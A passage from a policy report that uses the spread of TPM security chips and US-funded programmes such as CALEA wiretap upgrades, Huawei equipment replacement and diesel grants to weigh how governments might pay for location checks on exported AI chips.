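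Separate TPMs haven't become much cheaper. Findchips, a site that compares distributors' prices, lists a current Infineon model at between $2.77 and $5.74. The cost per computer fell because most PCs stopped needing a separate chip. In 2008 Intel was already offering its own TPM hardware for business PCs, and Infineon agreed to supply software for it, announcing the deal as a cost-effective option for PC designers (Infineon, 2008). From about 2013, Intel and then AMD built the TPM's functions into their processors and supporting chips, as a program running in a protected area.

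Building the TPM into the processor as a program made most of its cost fixed. If a designer spent $20 million writing and testing the program and sold 200 million processors, the TPM would cost 10 cents per processor. These numbers are illustrative, because neither Intel nor AMD publishes a price for the built-in version. In theory, a fixed cost like this should have almost no effect on what a PC buyer pays.

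The built-in version also removed a weakness that Anderson had pointed out, which is that an attacker can read data as it travels between a separate TPM and the processor. In 2024 a security researcher used a device costing less than $10 to steal a disk-encryption key from an older laptop this way in under a minute. But researchers in Berlin had broken AMD's built-in version in 2023, with a few hours of physical access. A smuggler, who can keep an AI chip for years, would have more time for such an attack than a laptop thief might.

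Bugs also inconvenienced PC owners. In 2022 AMD acknowledged that its built-in TPM could make some PCs freeze for a moment during normal use, and owners had to wait for an update.

### Microsoft makes the TPM compulsory

From July 2016, Microsoft required makers of new Windows 10 PC models to include TPM 2.0, a newer version of the standard, and to switch it on. Few buyers noticed, because the rule didn't affect the computers they already owned.

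Many more people noticed TPMs in June 2021, when Microsoft announced that Windows 11 would require TPM 2.0. Within a day, the asking price of some add-on TPMs on eBay rose from about $25 to about $100. Many of the buyers probably already had a TPM in their processor and only needed to turn it on in the computer's settings.

Windows 11 also required Secure Boot, which blocks unapproved software as the computer starts, and a processor from an approved list that mostly began with 2018 models. A 2017 laptop with a working TPM 2.0 could therefore still fail. The processor rule excluded more machines than the TPM rule. In 2021 Lansweeper, a company that tracks businesses' computers, found that about 44% of the machines it examined met the processor requirement and about 53% met the TPM requirement.

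The number of excluded machines fell as owners replaced them. In 2025 the software company ControlUp found that 13% of business PCs and a quarter of consumer PCs couldn't meet the processor, TPM or Secure Boot rules, according to Particle.news' *Microsoft Extends Free Windows 10 Security Updates to October 2026*. In 2023 the research firm Canalys had estimated that the end of Windows 10 could make about 240 million PCs hard to resell or reuse, and the American consumer group PIRG warned of up to 400 million. If there are 1.4 billion Windows PCs, those are 17% and 29% of the total. None of these estimates counts the TPM requirement separately, so they are upper limits on how many machines that requirement alone excluded.

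### Who paid to stay on Windows 10

Microsoft ended normal support for Windows 10 on 14 October 2025. The old system still runs, but without security updates it becomes easier to attack. Microsoft therefore sells Extended Security Updates, at very different prices for different customers:

| Customer | Price of updates |
|---|---|
| Households in the European Economic Area | Free |
| Households elsewhere | Free with settings sync, or 1,000 reward points, or $30 for up to ten PCs |
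| Schools | $1 per PC in the first year, doubling each year |
| Businesses | $61 per PC in the first year, doubling each year |
| Businesses using Microsoft's cloud tools to manage updates | $45 per PC in the first year |
| Users of Windows 10 on Microsoft's cloud PCs | Free |

Microsoft's *Windows 10 Consumer Extended Security Updates (ESU)* gives the household terms outside Europe, and Licensing School's *Windows 10 ESUs* gives the school price. *When to use Windows 10 Extended Security Updates* (Leznek, 2024) gives the terms for businesses. A business that joins in the second year must also pay for the first, so waiting doesn't save money.

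A business pays $61 per PC for updates in the first year, $122 in the second and $244 in the third, for a total of $427. If a new PC costs $800 and lasts five years, each year of delay saves about $160 before interest. Paying for updates is therefore cheaper than replacing the PC in the first two years, but not in the third. Because Microsoft raises the price each year, businesses have time to plan and then a financial reason to replace their PCs.

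Microsoft originally planned to charge all households for the extended updates. It then offered the free options, and after pressure from consumer groups it dropped the conditions about backups and reward points in Europe, according to Particle.news' *Microsoft Offers Free Windows 10 ESU to EEA Consumers Through October 2026*. In 2026 it extended the household programme by another year, to October 2027, by editing a support page instead of announcing it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft extends free Windows 10 security updates for a second year*. A private company can relax its own mandate quickly, which helps people with old machines but also rewards them for waiting.

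### How quickly users moved

StatCounter, which estimates market shares from visits to websites, recorded these shares of Windows PCs worldwide:

| Month | Windows 11 | Windows 10 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 34.9% | 61.8% |
| October 2025 | just over 55% | 41.7% |
| February 2026 | 72.8% | 26.3% |
| August 2026 | 68.6% | 30.2% |
| October 2026 | 74.2% | 25.2% |

The 2024 and 2025 figures come from heise online's *Windows 10* and Novyny.LIVE's *Windows 10 is falling behind*. The February figures come from Windows Report's *Windows 11 Market Share Explodes to 72.78% in February 2026*. The August figures are calculated from the monthly changes in WinFuture's *Windows 10 fällt auf historisches Tief* (2026), and the latest figures come from WinFuture's *Windows 11 legt unaufhaltsam zu* (2026).

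The monthly figures for Windows 11's share are too erratic to take literally. They show a gain of more than ten percentage points in February 2026, which would be about 145 million of 1.4 billion PCs, and then a loss of four points by August, though few people return to an older system. The longer trend, in which Windows 11's share roughly doubled in two years, is more believable.

Businesses seem to have moved faster than households. Lansweeper, whose data come largely from organisations, found Windows 10 on only one in six Windows PCs in July 2026, according to TechSpot's *One in six Windows PCs still runs Windows 10* (2026). We would expect this if businesses face a rising fee and households don't. But businesses also replace computers more often and had fewer machines that failed the requirements, so the fee may explain only part of the difference.

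The deadline also led some buyers to get new PCs early, as truck buyers have done before new emissions rules. WinFuture's *Nach dem Pseudo-Boom die Flaute* (2026) reports that Windows sales to PC makers fell sharply once the demand caused by the end of support had faded. A shortage of memory chips hit the PC market at the same time, so it isn't clear how much of the fall came from early buying.

### What owners use the TPM for

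Windows 11's share shows how many people have a supported system, but not how many would have chosen a TPM. Most owners now use a TPM without knowing it, because Windows relies on the chip for disk encryption and sign-in.

Disk encryption offers the clearest benefit to the owner. Suppose a company with 10,000 laptops loses 100 a year, and each loss of unprotected data costs it $5,000. Encrypting the disks would save $50 per laptop per year, many times the price of the chip. Software can encrypt a disk without a TPM, as the military's purchases in 2007 showed. The TPM mainly makes encryption more convenient, because it can unlock the disk at start-up without an extra password.

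The TPM also makes a short PIN safe enough for signing in. A program could try all 10,000 four-digit PINs almost instantly if nothing slowed it down. With Windows' usual settings, the TPM blocks further guesses after 32 failures and then allows one more every ten minutes, so trying every PIN would take about 69 days.

These benefits existed long before most people enjoyed them. Microsoft introduced BitLocker in 2007, but left it out of the home editions of Windows Vista, and many TPMs were switched off. The private benefit was large enough to justify a $4 chip, but few owners found the setting and turned it on. Use became common after Microsoft and the PC makers turned it on for them.

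Online games are different because players benefit from the chips in other players' computers. Riot Games has required TPM 2.0 for its shooter *Valorant* on Windows 11 since 2021, and *Battlefield 6* and *Call of Duty: Black Ops 7* introduced similar requirements in 2025. A game company can use attestation to check for altered start-up software, and it can ban a particular TPM. A cheater who loses a free account can open another in minutes, but getting around a ban on a built-in TPM may require buying a new processor for $150 or more.

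An honest player gains little from proving that their own PC is free of cheating software, but gains a lot if everyone else has to prove it. The game company can enforce this without inspectors or fines by blocking PCs that don't provide this proof. The company bears part of the cost, since some customers can't play and may ask for refunds.

### Workarounds and national alternatives

Some owners install Windows 11 on unsupported PCs by bypassing the hardware checks. Microsoft doesn't promise updates for these machines, but it has no strong reason to stop every bypass because it loses little from each one. A bypass on one PC doesn't weaken the disk encryption on anybody else's. Bypasses are a bigger problem for export controls, because one that works on a single smuggled chip may work on thousands.

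China objected to a security component whose design and keys came from foreign companies. It restricted foreign TPMs and promoted its own standard, which uses Chinese encryption methods. TPM 2.0 later allowed a choice of methods, including Chinese ones, so Chinese manufacturers could make chips that met the international standard. That compromise worked because both sides wanted secure PCs, but it would not work for a location check meant to keep chips out of China. The suspicion of Nvidia's H20 suggests that the Chinese government distinguishes between the two cases.

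### How far the case applies to AI chips

The TPM's history shows that a security function can reach nearly every new machine of one kind without a law requiring it. We can't tell from this history alone whether Microsoft's 2016 rule was necessary, because there is no comparison group in which Microsoft never made the rule. Intel and AMD were already building the function into processors, and Apple, which doesn't need Microsoft's permission to sell a Mac, added its own security chips to Macs in the late 2010s. Protecting keys may have been worth the small cost by then, even without the rule.

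AI chips share the features that made TPMs cheap to spread. A few companies design most of the processors, and one of them is powerful enough to set conditions for its customers. Nvidia's newest chips already contain attestation keys, so a basic location check needs little or no new hardware. Getting the mechanism into new chips therefore needn't take the 14 years that passed between the first ThinkPads with TPMs and Microsoft's rule.

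Keeping a location check in use on AI chips will be harder. With disk encryption, the TPM protects the owner from a thief, so the owner has no reason to break it, but a smuggler has a strong reason to break a location check. Anti-cheat rules in games are a closer comparison, but they work because players need the game company's servers, whereas a smuggled AI chip can train a model without contacting Nvidia.

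Nvidia could refuse software updates and repairs to chips that fail the check, much as Microsoft withholds updates from old systems. That would make smuggled chips less useful over time, though some owners will keep using a system without updates for years. Windows 7 still had 0.43% of StatCounter's total in October 2026, almost seven years after Microsoft ended its free support. If there are 1.4 billion Windows PCs, that is about 6 million machines.

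## Spending records of programmes in which government paid

A government that wants location checks on exported chips could pay for them. The United States has paid for changes to private companies' equipment before. It has bought wiretap software for phone companies, paid to replace Chinese equipment in small carriers' networks, and helped truck and bus owners buy cleaner engines. Budgets and audits show what the money bought, but rarely what the companies would have done without it.

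### Wiretap software for telephone switches

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) of 1994 requires phone companies to be able to pick out one customer's calls and deliver them to investigators who have a court order. Compliance mostly meant new software in switches, the machines that connect calls. Phone companies generally had to pay to make switches installed after 1 January 1995 compliant. Older switches counted as compliant unless the government agreed to pay for the upgrade, and Congress authorised $500 million for these upgrades.

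The FBI managed the money and spent most of it on software licences, according to DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2008):

| Use of the money | Amount |
|---|---|
| Software licences | $451.7m |
| Deploying, activating and testing the software | $7.5m |
| Taken back by Congress in 2007 | $40.3m |

The FBI bought the licences from manufacturers such as Nortel and Lucent, so carriers received the software free. It expected a bulk purchase to cost less than repaying carriers one by one, and it negotiated prices well below the manufacturers' first offers. But the manufacturers refused to provide adequate data on their costs, so the FBI couldn't tell how inflated those offers were. For lack of that data, the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act*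 (2004) offers no opinion on whether the prices were reasonable.

The software was also useless until carriers activated it. By the time of the 2004 audit, the FBI had spent or committed about $450 million, and the software was on about 7,900 of 16,800 switches, or roughly $57,000 per switch with the software. Yet the FBI estimated that only 10% to 20% of landline switches had working wiretap software.

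Activation was cheap by comparison. In 2005 the FBI agreed to pay two carriers about $2,500 per switch, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2006). At that price, activating all 11,742 of the older landline switches would have cost about $29 million, less than Congress later took back. Other carriers wanted far more, including one that asked for $170 million, enough for 68,000 switches at $2,500 each. Earlier estimates from three carriers had together exceeded the whole $500 million. Some of the gap came from disagreement about what the law covered, since carriers included operating and support costs that the FBI wouldn't pay.

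### Waiting for the money

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that as of March 1998, more than three years after the law passed, carriers had not modified any equipment under it and the FBI had paid nothing. Carriers and the FBI were still arguing over what a compliant switch had to do. Industry groups wrote the technical standard, but the FBI wanted more features, and the dispute went through the courts until 2002. Carriers also sued over the meaning of "installed or deployed", which determined which switches the government would pay for.

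Five landline carriers told the auditors for the 2006 report that all 1,285 of their newer switches complied, but only 1,624 of their 4,135 older ones, or 39%, did. One carrier had upgraded none of its 1,900 older switches, while another had upgraded all 634 of its older switches. The carriers that hadn't finished said they were waiting for FBI money.

This is fairly good evidence that the promise of payment caused delay, because it compares switches owned by the same companies. Older switches may also have been harder to upgrade, but the carrier that upgraded all 634 showed that it was possible. The carriers reported the numbers themselves, and nobody checked them. The mandate for newer switches was also slow. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the industry, kept extending the original deadline of October 1998, in many cases to 2004.

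By 2006, almost 90% of wiretaps were on mobile phones, so the older landline switches mattered much less than they had in 1994. AI chips go out of date faster than telephone switches. If a government spent even four years negotiating the price of adding location checks to Nvidia's Hopper chips, owners might retire many of the chips before the work began.

The FBI's spending also did not cover staff. In a December 2005 survey, carriers said that 1,530 of 3,858 switches couldn't produce a compliant wiretap. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, the software was installed and active on 1,210 of these, but the carrier's staff had no training in using it or had not otherwise made it available. The FBI paid the two carriers $4.5 million for activation, relying on their certificates without testing any of the switches itself. A government that subsidised location checks could avoid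 both problems by paying only for chips that respond to the landmark servers.

Even when the law clearly divides costs between the government and companies, a company may bill the government for its own share. CALEA let carriers bill investigators for the reasonable expense of each wiretap, but not for upgrading their equipment. In 2014 the government sued the phone company Sprint over its wiretap bills (Department of Justice, 2014). The complaint, quoted in emptywheel (2014), alleged that Sprint had hidden upgrade costs in the bills, inflating them by about 58% and costing the government more than $21 million. Sprint settled the following year for $15.5 million. A cloud provider that could bill the government for each identity check could likewise include its general security costs.

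### Replacing Huawei and ZTE equipment

The Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act became law in March 2020. It requires the FCC to list equipment that threatens national security and to fund its replacement (Congressional Research Service, *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program*, 2025). The programme, usually called "rip and replace", mainly concerns equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. It is for smaller companies, with a limit of ten million customers, and carriers with two million or fewer had priority (PolicyRisk, *§1603 Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program*).

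Congress provided $1.9 billion in December 2020, but the FCC approved cost estimates of $4.98 billion. The FCC therefore offered the priority carriers about 39.5% of their approved costs. A carrier with a $10 million project could claim $3.95 million and had to cover the other $6.05 million itself, because it still had to remove all the listed equipment. In December 2024 Congress let the FCC borrow the remaining $3.08 billion, and in spring 2025 the FCC raised the priority carriers' funding to 100%.

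| Date of FCC report | Share of priority carriers' costs funded | Completed projects |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | about 39.5% | 5 carriers |
| December 2025 | 100% | 13 of 126 applications |
| June 2026 | 100% | 53 of 126 applications |

These figures cover projects that carriers had formally certified as finished. The first comes from the FCC, the second from its *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Seventh Report* (2025) and the third from its *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). The December 2025 figure understates progress because some carriers had certified completion on the smaller budget and then reopened their projects when more money arrived, so the number of certificates fell after the top-up. Including carriers that had finished but not yet certified, the FCC put completion at 21% in December 2025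 and 42% by June 2026.

The extra money probably helped a lot. Before it arrived, half of the participants said they couldn't finish without more support, and 85% of requests for extra time mentioned funding. Competitive Carriers Association's *Statement by CCA President & CEO Tim Donovan* (2024) quotes these figures from the FCC chair's letter to Congress. The association represents carriers and wanted the money, but by late 2025 carriers had stopped citing lack of funds as an obstacle. The top-up also came with a new deadline of 8 May 2026, and the number of certificates rose fourfold in the six months around that date, so the completion figures don't isolate the effect of the money.

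By the end of May 2026, the FCC had approved $1.49 billion in claims, less than Congress had provided in 2020. This is consistent with a shortage because each carrier had its own limit, so one could run out of money while another had barely started. A carrier that doubted it would receive the other 60% also had good reason to delay. Claims will keep arriving for months after the work ends. Some of the $4.98 billion in estimates may also have been too high, which the final accounts should show.

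Full funding didn't remove the practical problems. In the latest updates, about 35% of carriers reported trouble getting new equipment, 15% a shortage of workers, 15% bad weather and 11% delays with permits or access to sites. The first three figures had risen since the previous report, perhaps because the easier projects had finished and were no longer counted. The FCC granted 26 extensions in May and four more on 10 June (Neenan, 2026, *FCC Grants Four More Rip and Replace Extensions*). It has also granted one to Copper Valley Wireless.

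The FCC (2026) announced in September that it had repaid the $3.08 billion loan early, helped by an auction of radio spectrum with winning bids of $3.572 billion. The programme still had a cost, because the government could have used the auction money for something else.

The FCC checked its spending much more closely than the FBI had. A contractor and FCC staff compare each claim with invoices and a catalogue of typical prices, and the FCC considers less than 0.1% of payments improper. This is good evidence against fraud, though a carrier can follow every rule and still buy more equipment than it needed. Inspections continue after payment. In May 2026 the FCC proposed a $14,000 penalty for a company that had refused to let inspectors in. A provider in Utah agreed to pay $11,000 because it couldn't confirm that it had destroyed its old equipment, according to Law360's *Utah Broadband Settles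 FCC Probe Over Lost Huawei Gear*. These sums are small, but the FCC can also demand that a company return all the money it received.

### Grants for cleaner diesel engines

The FCC could assume that few small carriers would have thrown away working equipment without being told to. Grants for diesel engines are harder to judge, because trucks and buses wear out and owners eventually replace them anyway.

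Under the Diesel Emissions Reduction Act of 2005, EPA helps owners clean up or replace old engines. In a 2019 report to Congress, EPA counted $629 million in grants from 2008 to 2016 for about 67,300 engines, or roughly $9,350 each. This average covers very different projects, from truck exhaust catalysts that can cost less than $4,000 to new locomotive engines that can cost hundreds of thousands.

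EPA has generally been willing to pay the full cost of an exhaust filter or catalyst, but only about a quarter of the price of a new diesel truck. The difference makes sense because the truck owner gains almost nothing from a filter, whereas a new truck is also more reliable and uses less fuel. By the same principle, a government might pay the whole cost of a tamper-resistant chip enclosure that only helps enforce export controls, but little or none of the cost of attestation that a cloud provider can advertise to hospitals.

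EPA doesn't pay for replacements that would have happened through normal turnover, and the owner must scrap the old engine. But owners know much better than EPA when they planned to buy their next truck. If half of the owners would have acted anyway, the cost per additional engine would be $18,700 instead of $9,350. A grant that brings a replacement forward by three years provides only three years of cleaner air, however long the new engine lasts.

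For several years EPA chose the winners of its school-bus rebates by lottery, so the losing districts show what happens without the money. Pedde and colleagues used these lotteries in a 2023 study of school attendance and found the clearest gains in districts that had applied to replace buses built before 1990. The rebates probably sped up some replacements, because winning would hardly have affected attendance if all the losers had bought cleaner buses at the same time. But attendance figures can't show what share of the losers replaced their buses without help.

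The economists Judson Boomhower and Lucas Davis (2014) studied a Mexican programme that subsidised efficient refrigerators and air conditioners. The size of the subsidy changed at certain levels of past electricity use, so they could compare households just above and below each cut-off. They estimated that about half of the participants would have bought the appliance without a subsidy. This figure doesn't transfer directly from households to truck fleets, but it is a reason to doubt any programme that counts every grant as a success.

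### Research grants and pilots for AI chips

The AI subsidies under discussion are mostly at an earlier stage than these programmes. The June draft of the Chip Security Act, which the House Rules Committee published, would give the Commerce Department 210 days after enactment to report on possible mechanisms, research needs and incentives for that research. Commerce would reassess the mechanisms every year from the second year to the fifth, including how much it would cost to defeat them on a large scale. If it found stronger mechanisms were needed, it would have to develop incentives for those too.

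Research on tamper resistance is a strong candidate for public money. A design that withstands tampering by a well-equipped smuggler would be useful to every chip designer, so each has a reason to let another pay for it. The FBI bought a separate licence from each company, which the government could avoid here by requiring the researchers to publish the design. The government could also insist on seeing the costs before it signs a contract.

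Pilots are cheap. Before the 2002 Winter Olympics, the FBI arranged for the phone company Qwest to prepare 29 switches around Salt Lake City for wiretaps and paid it $33,383 for testing. A similar trial could measure how accurately landmark servers locate chips in Southeast Asia, where nobody has tested them. At prices estimated by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, 36 servers would cost between $126,000 and $342,000 for the first year, plus staff wages. Carriers' experience under CALEA is also a reason to test first. They complained of having to fix manufacturers' faulty wiretap software at significant expense, and they asked the government to provide a place to test it. The FBI replied that the law gave it no money for this.

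A government could also subsidise customers. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, suggests that subsidising access to monitored cloud services would keep more AI work where someone can audit it. If a chip rents for $2 an hour and the government pays half, $100 million would cover about 11,400 chips for a year. The subsidy could attract a university in Brazil that would otherwise use an unmonitored provider. Gomes acknowledges that it would do little about a laboratory that wants to avoid monitoring.

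### How an easier licence works as a payment

The Commerce Department could reward designers whose chips carry location checks by approving their export licences faster or allowing sales to more countries. These benefits would be valuable to designers and require no payment from the government.

Suppose a designer earns a profit of $15,000 per chip and has an order for 10,000 chips. If a location check gets the licence approved six months sooner, the designer receives its $150 million profit six months earlier. At 8% annual interest, that is worth $6 million, or $600 per chip, so a check that costs $100 per chip is easily worth adding. If Commerce would otherwise have refused the licence, the check is worth up to $15,000 per chip.

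An easier licence is worth almost nothing to a designer that can sell the same chips at home for nearly the same profit. It is therefore a weak incentive while chips are scarce and a much stronger one when supply catches up with demand. Its value also depends on how hard the ordinary licence is to get. Commerce could raise that value by processing everyone else's applications more slowly, but designers without the check would then bear the burden through longer waits.

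O'Gara and colleagues warn that governments might need extremely high confidence in hardware mechanisms before rolling back existing controls. If Commerce rewarded a weak mechanism and 1% of the 10,000 chips (100 chips) reached a banned buyer, the harm to the public would not appear in any budget.

Commerce can withdraw a licence preference from a company that stops running the checks, whereas recovering a grant may take a lawsuit. Designers can also receive the preference without a long argument over costs like the one between the FBI and the carriers. But auditors would have no equivalent of CALEA's accounts to examine unless Commerce published how many licences it had eased and how many of the chips exported under them later went missing.

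### Who should get the money

The argument for public payment is strongest where the benefit goes to the public and the company is too small to spread the set-up cost over many chips. Grants of $50,000 to 200 small cloud providers would cost $10 million. The telecom programme used customer numbers to give smaller carriers priority. It paid their approved costs in full first, and Level 3, a much larger company, then received less than 30% of its approved costs.

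Paying Nvidia is much harder to justify. If checks on 500,000 exported chips cost $50 million, Nvidia could cover them with less than an hour and a half of operating profit at its latest quarter's rate. It already requires foreign neoclouds to use its monitoring tool, so a grant for that tool would pay for something it is doing anyway. Public money would make more sense for stronger hardware that Nvidia has no commercial reason to build.

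A promise of money can also delay companies that would otherwise have acted. A designer that could add a location check next month might wait to see which incentives Commerce recommends after 210 days. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by making chips sold after the law's announcement ineligible and paying a fixed amount for each older chip that passes a check by a set date. The full amount would have to be available from the start, because owners who received only 39.5% of it might wait for the rest, as many rural carriers did.
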